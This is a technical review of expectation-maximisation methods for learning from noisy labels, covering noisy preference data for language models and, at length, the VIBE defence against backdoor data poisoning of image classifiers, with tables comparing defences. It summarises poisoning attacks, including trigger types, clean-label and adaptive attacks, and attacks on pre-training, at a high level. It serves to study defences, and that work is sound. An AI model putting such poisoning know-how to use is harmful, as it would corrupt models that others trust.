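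Wu and Fan (2020), in *A Practical Framework for Relation Extraction with Noisy Labels*, applied EM to text. The task is to identify how two names in a sentence are related, and the labels come from a database. If the database lists a relation for a pair of names, every sentence containing both gets that label, even a sentence about something else. Wu and Fan use two hidden variables: the true relation, and whether the recorded one is correct. If $g(x)$ is the estimated probability that the label of sentence $x$ is correct, the noise model is

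$$p(y|l,x) = g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y=l] + \big(1-g(x)\big)\,T[l,y],$$

where $T$ has zeros on its diagonal and describes only the errors. The chance of an error can therefore vary from sentence to sentence, while the pattern of errors stays fixed. This is a sensible compromise between a single table and a fully input-dependent model.

Wu and Fan update $T$ in closed form but do not train the classifier on the exact posterior. When the label may be wrong, the training target spreads its weight over other relations according to $T$ alone, regardless of the probability the classifier assigns to each one for that sentence. The system matched or beat earlier methods on two datasets. It also used the pretrained language model BERT and a second noise-handling loss, so we can't tell from its overall score how much EM helped.

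### Imprecise Label Learning

The most thorough image experiments come from Chen and colleagues, who call their method imprecise label learning (ILL).

ILL learns a class-conditional $T$ together with the classifier. With $x_{\text{w}}$ for the mildly altered copy of an image and $x_{\text{s}}$ for the heavily altered one, it minimises

$$-\sum_l q(l|x_{\text{w}},y)\,\ln q_\theta(l|x_{\text{s}},y)\;-\;\ln\sum_l T[l,y]\,p(l|x_{\text{w}}).$$

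In the first term, $q$ is the current posterior for the mild copy, used as a fixed target, and $q_\theta$ is the posterior for the heavy copy. The second term is the forward-correction loss.

This loss follows from EM by Bayes' rule. The M-step objective $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln T[l,y] + \ln p(l|x)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(l|x,y)] + \ln p(y|x)$. If both terms use the same copy of the image and a fresh $q$, the first term is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and only the noise layer's gradient remains. With two different copies, the first term also contributes to the gradient.

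Suppose the photograph has the label "dog", the noise rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the mild copy and 0.7 on the heavy copy. The posteriors for cat are then 0.69 and 0.37, so the first term has a gradient of $0.37 - 0.69 = -0.32$ on the heavy copy's "cat" score, and training raises that score despite the "dog" label. The two posteriors match only when the heavy copy's prediction also reaches 0.9, because both contain the same entries of $T$. The first term therefore trains the network to make the same prediction for both copies, even if that prediction is wrong.

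Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, and on the web image sets Clothing1M and WebVision with natural noise. Here are the method's test accuracies in percent, alongside those of plain cross-entropy and two strong earlier methods, DivideMix and SOP. DivideMix uses two networks to pick out suspect labels, and SOP learns a separate noise term for every example.

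| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | SOP | ILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 80.7 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 65.8 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 82.2 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 47.1 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
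| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 23.8 | 60.2 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 43.3 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 75.8 |
| Clothing1M | 69.1 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| WebVision | – | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.4 |

A classifier can reach 94% accuracy with four in five labels wrong because symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly across the classes. Of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled "cat", about 1,000 really are cats and only about 444 come from each of the other nine classes, so cats are still the largest group by more than two to one.

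Asymmetric noise is harder in this respect, even at half the rate. It moves labels only between particular pairs of classes, so an image gets the right label just 60% of the time and the partner class's label the other 40%. On CIFAR-100 with this noise, ILL scored 2.2 points below SOP, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their noise model being too simple. That explanation is doubtful, because flipping labels between fixed pairs of classes is class-conditional noise, which a full transition matrix can represent exactly. A likelier cause is the difficulty of estimating a matrix with 9,900 free parameters from 500 images per class. The gap may also be partly chance, since ILL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three runs.

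The method breaks down when good labels are scarce. In one CIFAR-10 test, only 1,000 of the 50,000 images had labels. Each label was a list of candidate classes, and 30% of the lists were corrupted. Accuracy was 81% when each wrong class had a 10% chance of being added to a list, and 38% when that chance was 50%.

These scores date from 2023 and do not show the best results in 2026. CIFAR-10 also leaves little room to distinguish between methods. On a version relabelled by people, ILL reached 96.4% with the annotators' combined labels and 96.2% with the original clean ones. Newer benchmarks use harder conditions. The 2025 medical-image benchmark corrupts up to 90% of the labels, and the one by Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) makes the errors depend on how legible each image is.

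### How much of the gain comes from the noise model?

ILL and Patrini and colleagues' forward correction perform differently on labels with natural errors, even though ILL's second term is the same likelihood that forward correction maximises. The likelihood therefore probably doesn't explain most of ILL's gain. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N in this table are the hand-relabelled versions, and "worst" means that the dataset keeps a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one.

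| Data | Cross-entropy | Forward correction | ILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 77.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
| Clothing1M | 69.1 | 69.8 | 74.0 |

Forward correction gains at most about two points over plain training, while ILL gains between 5 and 16. Part of this could come from how each method obtains $T$, although Feng and colleagues found in 2026 that even a correct $T$ doesn't guarantee good results. Most of the difference probably comes from what ILL adds to the likelihood: the consistency term, stronger augmentation (altering images during training), and a loss that balances the class sizes.

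Chen and colleagues removed two of these additions, one at a time. Their ablation table lists noise rates of 50% and 10%, but the full methods' scores match the scores reported for 80% noise elsewhere in the paper, so the table's headings are probably wrong.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ILL | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| ILL without strong augmentation | 93.6 | 65.9 |
| ILL without class balancing | 94.2 | 66.1 |
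| SOP | 94.0 | 63.3 |
| SOP without strong augmentation | 66.9 | 36.6 |
| SOP without class balancing | 93.0 | 62.9 |

Without strong augmentation, SOP loses almost all of its advantage over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds of it on CIFAR-100, but ILL loses less than a point on either. Neither augmentation nor class balancing alone can therefore explain ILL's result on symmetric noise. The remaining explanations are the noise model and the consistency term, and no run separates their effects. A control could keep the ordinary loss on the recorded label and apply the consistency term directly to the classifier's predictions. This would be better than fixing $T$ to the identity, which would also make the consistency term vanish because both posteriors would put all their weight on the recorded label.

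Augmentation has a clearer effect in the experiments with candidate lists. On CIFAR-10, where each wrong class had a 50% chance of joining an image's list, ILL reached 95.9%, compared with 94.9% for ordinary training on the correct labels. Resolving the lists perfectly would only recover those correct labels, so the extra percentage point must come from the rest of the training recipe. Without strong augmentation, ILL scored 94.5%, slightly below ordinary training. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where ILL scored 74.0% with strong augmentation and 72.7% without it, compared with 73.6% for training on the correct labels.

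### Preferences between two answers

Developers often train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the one they think is better, and training makes the model favour answers like the one picked. Predicting the annotator's choice is a two-class problem, and the labels are noisy because annotators misread, hurry and misclick.

In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the language model acts as the classifier. Let $h$ measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the recorded winner relative to the loser, compared with a fixed reference model. DPO models the probability that the recorded winner is really better as $p = \sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a chosen constant.

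Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treat the correctness of each recorded preference as hidden. Annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability of recording the right preference. The E-step computes the probability that preference $i$ is correct, and the M-step averages those probabilities over the annotator's $N_k$ preferences:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}, \qquad \eta_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \text{ by } k} w_i.$$

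The language model then trains on $w_i$ as a soft target. In practice, RE-PO recomputes $w_i$ for every minibatch and moves $\eta_k$ a tenth of the way towards the minibatch average.

With a reliability of 0.9, a model probability of $p = 0.5$ gives $w = 0.9$. This is the same as *label smoothing*, which replaces every hard label with a fixed soft one. If the model later gives the recorded preference a probability of only 0.02, $w$ drops to 0.16. The gradient is $p - w$, and a freshly computed $w$ is larger than $p$ whenever the reliability is above one half, so a preference with a low $w$ still pulls the model towards the recorded winner, only more weakly. Cao and colleagues say that a low $w$ reverses the direction of training, but this can't happen when $w$ is freshly computed, for the same reason as in forward correction.

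One preference got a very low $w$, 0.037, and the low confidence looks justified. The prompt asked only for a category number, and both answers gave the right one, 13. The recorded winner then invented further problems and solved some of them wrongly, while the loser added one short explanation.

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related losses, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The scores below are length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares answers with reference outputs.

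| Loss | Mistral: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama 3: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beats the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 points on average, and beats label smoothing in six. Smoothing gains only about 0.1 points on average. It also softens the labels but treats every preference alike, so EM's benefit seems to come from adjusting the weight for each preference.

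The DPO rows are the fairest test, because RE-PO changes some of the other losses in a second way. It converts a loss into a probability by applying $\sigma$ to the loss for the reversed preference minus the loss for the recorded one. IPO's loss is $(h-c)^2$ with $c = 1/(2\beta)$, so the difference is

$$(h+c)^2 - (h-c)^2 = 4ch = \frac{2h}{\beta}.$$

The resulting probability, $\sigma(2h/\beta)$, is DPO's formula with a different constant. Adding RE-PO to IPO therefore also replaces IPO's squared loss with a logistic one, and some of the gain may come from that change. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses like IPO's.

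The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues varied the initial reliability and how quickly it was updated. Their chosen combination scored 35.5%, and the other seven scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above standard DPO's 28.5%. Without the length correction, the two slowest update speeds scored slightly below standard DPO. A gain of two to five points is probably more realistic than seven.

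The data in all of these runs had no annotator identities, so RE-PO learned a single reliability for the whole dataset. A separate experiment used MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama 3, and the gains were similar with a different judge. Most annotators got a high reliability, with a tail of much lower values. A run on the same data with one shared reliability would show whether telling annotators apart mattered.

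A low reliability estimate is harder to interpret. On real data, the algorithm measures how well an annotator agrees with the model, so a careful person with unusual taste can get the same estimate as a careless one. Cao and colleagues do prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model already gives the correct preference probabilities. The estimates also closely followed the actual error rates in a test with artificial noise, which used GPT-4o's choices as the truth.

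### Users as annotators

Chatbot users also compare answers when the service shows them two and asks which is better. They know what they wanted from their question, but they may click at random. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with models of unequal quality. An attentive user should then pick the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one.

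The hidden variable here is the attentiveness $a_j$ of user $j$, between 0 and 1. If model A's answer is better than model B's in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, the user picks A with probability

$$\frac12 + a_j\left(\mu - \frac12\right).$$

A user with attentiveness $a_j = 0$ clicks at random, and one with $a_j = 1$ picks A as often as the whole population would. An attentiveness of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of 0.9 in RE-PO, because half of the random clicks are right by chance. EM estimates the distribution of attentiveness across users, and then the posterior over each user's attentiveness.

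The calculation uses how often each user picked A, but not the prompts or the answers. It also requires $\mu$, because users who pick A 60% of the time may be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly careless with $\mu = 1$ and $a_j = 0.2$. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ separately by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

They tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model (a network that scores answers) made the attentive choices, and coin flips made the careless ones. They kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on those users' preferences. This table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, for three pairs of answering models:

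| Share of comparisons A wins ($\mu$) | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, every user picks A half the time, so the estimate of attentiveness is useless, as the formula predicts. At $\mu = 0.74$, a user with attentiveness 0.98 picks A about 37 times in 50, and one with attentiveness 0.2 about 27 times, which is usually enough to tell them apart. But the simulated users behave almost exactly as the algorithm assumes. Real users may prefer the weaker model's shorter answers, and the filter would discard their preferences as if they were careless.

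Sorting users by how many times they picked A would have kept the same people in this experiment, apart from ties, without any EM. Every user had the same number of comparisons and the same $\mu$, so the estimated attentiveness rises with the number of times a user picked A. The estimated distribution becomes useful when users have made different numbers of comparisons, because picking A 9 times out of 10 is weaker evidence of attention than picking it 45 times out of 50.

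## How does the method defend against poisoned training data?

Methods designed to handle annotators' mistakes can fail completely against a backdoor. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tests four such methods, including DivideMix, on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changes only labels. With all four, the trained network still put every triggered image in the attacker's class. Clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 92%, so there would have been little sign of a problem on an ordinary test set.

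On CIFAR-100, a defence called DBD did substantially reduce the same attack's success. DBD first learns image features without any labels. VIBE, which Sabolić and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, starts the same way and then runs EM on those features.

### Features learned without the labels

*Self-supervised* learning trains a network on images without their labels. A common version makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar feature vectors and different images dissimilar ones. VIBE trains a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on the poisoned dataset itself using a variant called All4One, which also compares each image with its neighbours.

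These images also contain the triggers, but an attacker who can change labels usually keeps the trigger small to avoid notice. A dog with a yellow square therefore still looks mostly like a dog, and its feature vector should end up near those of other dogs. Abbasi and colleagues similarly say that the benefit of such pipelines is that poisoned images form less of a separate cluster.

EM itself also needs a good starting point. When Sabolić and colleagues compared pretrained and random starting points, the pretrained network converged faster, reached a higher value of the lower bound that training maximises, and generalised almost as well as a network trained on clean labels.

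### Two sets of prototypes

VIBE represents the classes with two sets of unit vectors, called *prototypes*. The clean prototypes $\mu_l$ are the classifier's class vectors, and each corrupted prototype $\eta_y$ represents a recorded label $y$. Because the prototypes are unit vectors, the dot product of any two measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.

The classifier's formula follows from Bayes' rule if each class forms a von Mises–Fisher cluster, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. The image-dependent noise model compares the corrupted prototypes with the sum of the clean prototype and the image vector $v$:

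$$p(y|l,x) = \frac{\exp\big(\nu\,\eta_y\cdot(\mu_l + v)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\nu\,\eta_{y'}\cdot(\mu_l + v)\big)}.$$

The constant $\nu$ is 10 for datasets with up to 30 classes and 20 for those with more. Leaving out $v$ gives the simpler noise model, a fixed table $p(y|l)$.

Suppose $\mu_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.22 more similar to $\eta_{\text{dog}}$ than to $\eta_{\text{cat}}$. With $\nu = 10$, the fixed table then labels dogs "dog" nine times as often as "cat". In the image-dependent model, a trigger can reverse those odds to nine to one for "cat" by producing a $v$ that is 0.44 more similar to $\eta_{\text{cat}}$ than to $\eta_{\text{dog}}$.

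This works only if $v$ encodes the trigger. If the pre-trained features ignored the yellow square completely, the noise model would give dogs with the square the same label probabilities as dogs without it. But the classifier uses the same $v$, and it would work best with features that ignore the square. VIBE leaves this trade-off to training, where the gradient steps update the feature extractor together with the prototypes.

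### The training loop and its cost

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the feature extractor on the images without their labels.
2. Delete one group of outlying images if it lies far enough from the rest. This step is there for clean-label attacks.
3. Run the E-step, with Sinkhorn–Knopp and $\lambda = 25$, to give every image a *pseudo-label*, which is the estimated distribution $q$ over its true class.
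4. Take 1,000 gradient steps on the classifier and the noise model, with the pseudo-labels fixed.
5. Return to step 3 until training reaches 30,000 steps, then keep only the feature extractor and the clean classifier.

Pre-training takes most of VIBE's training time. On a single 20 GB graphics card, it took 8.5 hours for CIFAR-100, and the EM stage took another 0.9. Two earlier defences, ASD and VaB, needed 3.8 and 2.7 hours in total on this dataset, so Sabolić and colleagues are a little generous in describing VIBE's requirements as similar to those of earlier defences. On ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, VIBE took 9.3 hours in total, against 7.2 for ASD and 51.5 for VaB. VIBE is clearly faster than DBD, which needs the same pre-training but has a longer second stage (5.4 hours against VIBE's 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and 7.7 against 2.3 on ImageNet-30).

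### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The main experiment compares VIBE with five defences that also work during training, each of which separates the backdoor from the useful data in its own way:

- **ABL** relies on networks learning backdoors quickly. As *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes it, ABL trains on everything for 20 epochs, sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, continues on the rest, and finally trains the network to unlearn the examples it set aside.
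- **DBD** learns features without labels and fits a classifier on top. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), it then splits the dataset in half and uses the half with the higher losses as unlabelled data.
- **CBD** deliberately trains a poisoned network first, then trains a second one to be as independent of it as possible.
- **ASD** keeps revising its division of the data into clean and poisoned parts during training.
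- **VaB** uses a poisoned network to pick out suspicious examples, then trains a clean one with semi-supervised learning.

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets adds a small patch, Blend a faint picture over the whole image, WaNet a slight warp, and Frequency a change to the image's frequency content. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to evade defences. LC is a clean-label attack, and the all-to-all attack moves a tenth of every class to the next class. Here are the attack success rates in percent:

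| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | CBD | ASD | VaB | VIBE, fixed table | VIBE, image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blend | 98.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 98.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 97.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | 100 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 80.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 97.8 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
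| Adap-Blend | 64.9 | 81.9 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 93.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 9.0 |
| LC | 99.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| All-to-all | 91.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 91.9 | 2.2 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Average, as published | 90.5 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 84.0 | 42.7 | 18.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Average, recalculated | 91.7 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 74.6 | 37.8 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

The published averages match the rows above them only for VIBE. After recalculation, ABL is still the best earlier defence, but its average is 12.2% instead of 16.0%. VIBE's lead over it is therefore 9 percentage points, rather than the more than 12 that Sabolić and colleagues report.

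The VIBE paper also says that its method outperforms every earlier defence on every attack, but its results table contradicts this. The image-dependent version of VIBE has the lowest ASR on four of the eight attacks. On Adap-Patch, its 8.6% is worse than ABL's 0.0%, VaB's 1.1% and DBD's 1.8%. On LC, its 6.0% is worse than DBD, ASD and ABL, which are all below 1.5%. At least one earlier defence also does slightly better on WaNet and the all-to-all attack.

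Much of VIBE's average lead comes from Adap-Blend alone. Over the other seven attacks, its image-dependent version has an average attack success rate of 2.4%, slightly higher than ABL's 2.2% and twice DBD's 1.2%. I don't think this undermines the method much, because averages are a poor guide to security. An attacker who knows which defence is in use will choose the attack that beats it. Every earlier defence has at least one attack that succeeds more than 80% of the time, whereas no attack succeeds more than 9.0% of the time against the image-dependent version of VIBE.

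VIBE also barely reduces accuracy on clean test images. Its image-dependent version averaged 94.3%, compared with 94.5% for the undefended network, about 92% for DBD and about 88% for ABL. With no attack, it reached 94.7%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training. DBD loses accuracy partly because it discards half the labels when only a tenth are poisoned.

A lower poisoning rate can make an attack harder to detect, but in principle it makes VIBE's task easier because more of the recorded labels are correct. With BadNets, the ASR against VIBE stayed low at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 20%, while several rival methods did worse at low rates. VIBE also withstood BadNets and LC combined in one dataset, with an ASR of about 2%. DBD stopped each attack individually but failed against the combination, with an ASR above 99% and a clean accuracy of 79.1%.

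### Larger datasets and frozen features

The next table gives average attack success rates on other datasets. The last three rows use features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on a separate image collection. Its weights stay frozen, and for these rows the "no defence" column shows results for a logistic regression on its features.

| Data and features | No defence | Best earlier defence | VIBE, fixed table | VIBE, image-dependent |
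|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 98.7 | 15.5 (ASD) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-30 | 98.3 | 0.2 (VaB) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen | 6.7 | 3.0 (DBD) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, frozen | 57.7 | 3.8 (DBD) | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, frozen | 3.7 | 1.0 (DBD) | 0.0 | 0.1 |

CIFAR-100 is the most demanding of these tests. Each class has only 500 images, so poisoning 10% of the dataset gives the target label to about 5,000 images, most of them from other classes. More than nine in ten images with that label are then mislabelled. The constraint on class totals is therefore much stronger here than on CIFAR-10.

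On CIFAR-100, VIBE's advantage is again that it never fails completely. ABL fails against BadNets, DBD against Frequency and VaB against WaNet, but on each of the four attacks some earlier defence matches or beats VIBE's image-dependent version. On ImageNet-30, VIBE and three earlier defences all have an average ASR of 0.5% or less. VIBE's clean accuracy is about 97%, two points above the best of those three.

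The results on ImageNet-1k are weaker evidence for VIBE than they seem, because most of the protection comes from the frozen DINOv2 features, before EM begins. Logistic regression on those features, with no defence, already holds the average ASR to 3.7%. Two of the five attacks, both designed to target many classes at once, succeed only 0.1% of the time against it, so they can't show whether VIBE helps.

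In this setting, EM mainly improves accuracy. A zero-shot classifier, which matches images to the written names of the classes and doesn't use the training labels, also reaches an ASR of 0.1% on ImageNet-1k, but its accuracy is only 69.0%. VIBE with the fixed table reaches 83.0%, so the poisoned labels are still worth using if a method can correct them. VIBE's image-dependent version is slightly less accurate than DBD (81.3% versus 81.6%).

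A harder test on the same dataset used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the poisoned images. VIBE kept the ASR at 0.1% and was more accurate than DBD. VIBE had to freeze this network too, so there is still no result for fully training the extractor at that scale.

### Reading the pseudo-labels and the noise model

The pseudo-labels matched 99% of the true labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. If these figures are for the usual 10% poisoning rate, about 90% of the recorded labels were already correct, so EM removed roughly nine tenths of the label errors on CIFAR-10 but only about half on CIFAR-100.

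The ASR on CIFAR-100 is nevertheless close to zero, because a wrong pseudo-label helps the attacker only if it is the attacker's label. Suppose a picture of a bus carries a trigger and the label "apple". If the E-step relabels it "truck", the classifier learns something false about buses, but the trigger still has no consistent link to apples. The limit on the target class's total makes this kind of error more likely than one that assigns the attacker's label.

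A defender can also use the fixed table $p(y|l)$, which closely matched the true rates in the all-to-all attack, to see what the attacker did. Even in the two inaccurate rows, the errors appear in the next class along, so the defender would know which pairs of classes to examine without knowing what the trigger looks like. But this attack was large and regular, and one that relabelled only 1% of a single class would leave an entry of 0.01, which might be hard to tell from estimation error.

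The positions of the prototypes are another clue. After training on data poisoned by BadNets with a single target label, the clean prototypes lie on ten separate clusters of images, but the corrupted prototype for the target label lies in the middle of all the data. This makes sense because images from every class carry that label.

VIBE can detect poisoned examples by comparing its pseudo-labels with the recorded labels. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests against BadNets, it found 99% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. PSBD, a specialised detector, found all the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. With 45,000 clean images, that is about 450 false alarms for VIBE and 4,500 for PSBD.

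### When the label is already correct

In a clean-label attack, the recorded labels are already right, so there are no wrong labels for EM to correct. The attacker adds a trigger to each image and distorts the image so that its normal content is hard to learn from, which makes the trigger the easiest evidence for the class. The M-step then trains the classifier to give each triggered image its recorded label, as ordinary training would.

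Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to defences such as DBD and ASD in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They argue that relying less on the labels doesn't help when the labels are intact and the trigger is in the images.

VIBE therefore needs a separate filter before EM. The filter connects each image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the pretrained feature space and uses a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into one more community than there are classes. It then finds the community with the greatest average distance from the others and deletes it if that distance exceeds 0.275. The idea is that clean-label attacks have to distort images heavily to succeed, so the poisoned images are far from all the natural ones.

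Sabolić and colleagues report these attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | No defence | VIBE without the filter | VIBE with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC | 99.9 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| SIG | 98.0 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| CLBA | 80.0 | 89.3 | 14.1 |

Without the filter, VIBE does no better than ordinary training against CLBA, as expected from the argument above. It does much better than ordinary training against LC and SIG, so pre-training without labels must offer some protection even when there is no label to correct. With the filter, VIBE still assigns about one in seven triggered images to the attacker's class under SIG and CLBA.

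Attacks that leave the labels unchanged are harder for VIBE to defend against than most of the others. This seems to conflict with the claim in a footnote of the paper that such attacks are "much easier to defend from".

The filter is also a deletion rule with a threshold, the kind of heuristic that Sabolić and colleagues criticise in other defences. An attacker who knows about it could look for distortions that keep the poisoned images closer to natural ones. The filter can also remove only one community, so if there were two separate groups of outliers, it would leave one behind. Sabolić and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25 and 0.30 and found almost no effect, but they used BadNets, an attack on which the filter deletes nothing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how carefully one must choose the threshold when the filter is needed.

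Other defences are just as uneven. ABL cuts the attack success rate to 0.1% for SIG and 1.3% for LC, but leaves it at 93.4% for CLBA. CBD has the published average closest to VIBE's, at 12.9% against 11.4%. CBD's three results actually average 21.2%, so this time the arithmetic error understates VIBE's lead.

### Attacking the pre-training

If the attacker can corrupt the features, the EM stage has little evidence that a poisoned label is wrong. Suppose the extractor gives every triggered image a vector near the target class's prototype. The classifier then assigns the image to the target class, which matches the recorded label, so multiplying the two pieces of evidence increases confidence in the wrong answer.

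CTRL is an attack of this type on self-supervised learning. Sabolić and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, an older pre-training method. Its ASR was 64.3% with a plain linear classifier, 30.6% with DBD and 26.8% with VIBE. Clean accuracy was 84.5% with VIBE and 51.4% with DBD. VIBE is still the better defence, but the attack works on more than a quarter of triggered images, which is a serious weakness.

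Pre-training with MIMIC, a method built to resist such poisoning, lowered VIBE's attack success rate (ASR) to 4.2%, but it also cut accuracy sharply, to 71.6%.

CTRL may be fragile, because it worked only when the poisoned images were stored with unusually high numerical precision. Saving them in the ordinary 8-bit format removed the effect. Sabolić and colleagues also failed to reproduce another published attack on self-supervised learning. However, poisoning is still a threat. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence for pretrained image encoders, lists four attacks that succeed between 51% and 95% of the time without a defence. Users who download a pretrained network instead of training one have to trust its supplier.

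The VIBE paper's own adaptive attack targets the same weak point. It uses a faint trigger chosen to move poisoned images towards the centre of the target class in feature space. Against ordinary training, this attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. With VIBE, the main text reports an attack success rate of 0.6% and a clean accuracy of 94.5%. The supplement reports 0.8% and 94.6%, a negligible difference.

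The more important limitation is that the attacker has to choose the trigger before the defender pretrains on the poisoned data. The defender's new extractor may represent that trigger quite differently from the extractor used to design it. The test would be stronger if the attacker anticipated the retraining or tried to exploit the equal class totals or the noise model.

### Will the results hold elsewhere?

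Published results for backdoor defences have often not held under harder conditions. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on such defences and ran about 3,000 experiments. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1k. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

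In Abad and colleagues' experiments, most defences that worked on MNIST became much less reliable on CIFAR-100 and failed on ImageNet-1k, either leaving the backdoor in place or destroying the classifier's accuracy. Only Metasift kept the attack success rate below 1% on ImageNet-1k with reasonable accuracy. ABL's accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-1k, although it had reached about 93% in VIBE's experiments on the 30-class subset. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are.

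They did not test VIBE, and their survey of nine conferences left out ICCV, where it appeared. By their criteria, VIBE's evaluation is better than most. It includes ImageNet-1k, accuracy without an attack, running times, an adaptive attack and results averaged over three runs. However, most of the attacks it uses are old, and its main large-scale results depend on features that already resist them.

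Another reason for caution is that different teams get very different results from the same defences. Xu and colleagues ran ABL, DBD and ASD on CIFAR-10 as rivals to their own method. This table sets their attack success rates beside those in the VIBE paper, in percent:

| Attack | ABL: VIBE paper | ABL: retest | DBD: VIBE paper | DBD: retest | ASD: VIBE paper | ASD: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
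| BadNets | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Blend | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| WaNet | 2.2 | 81.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| LC | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| SIG | 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 97.5 | 1.0 | 99.5 |

DBD stops LC completely in one paper and hardly at all in the other, a gap of 98 points. The attacks may have differed in strength or poisoning rate, and Sabolić and colleagues helped ABL by searching for its best setting against each attack. The 98-point gap is far larger than VIBE's lead over its rivals, and VIBE's numbers could shift by a similar amount if another team tested it.

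No other team seems to have published such a test by December 2026. An obvious start would be attacks that change only labels, such as FLIP, which the VIBE paper doesn't include. The method should handle them well, since every poisoned example has a wrong label to correct and an unaltered picture to correct it from. DBD's results in the retest are encouraging, since it held FLIP to 1.6%, while ABL left it at 99.6% and ASD at 62.2%.

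### Successors in 2026

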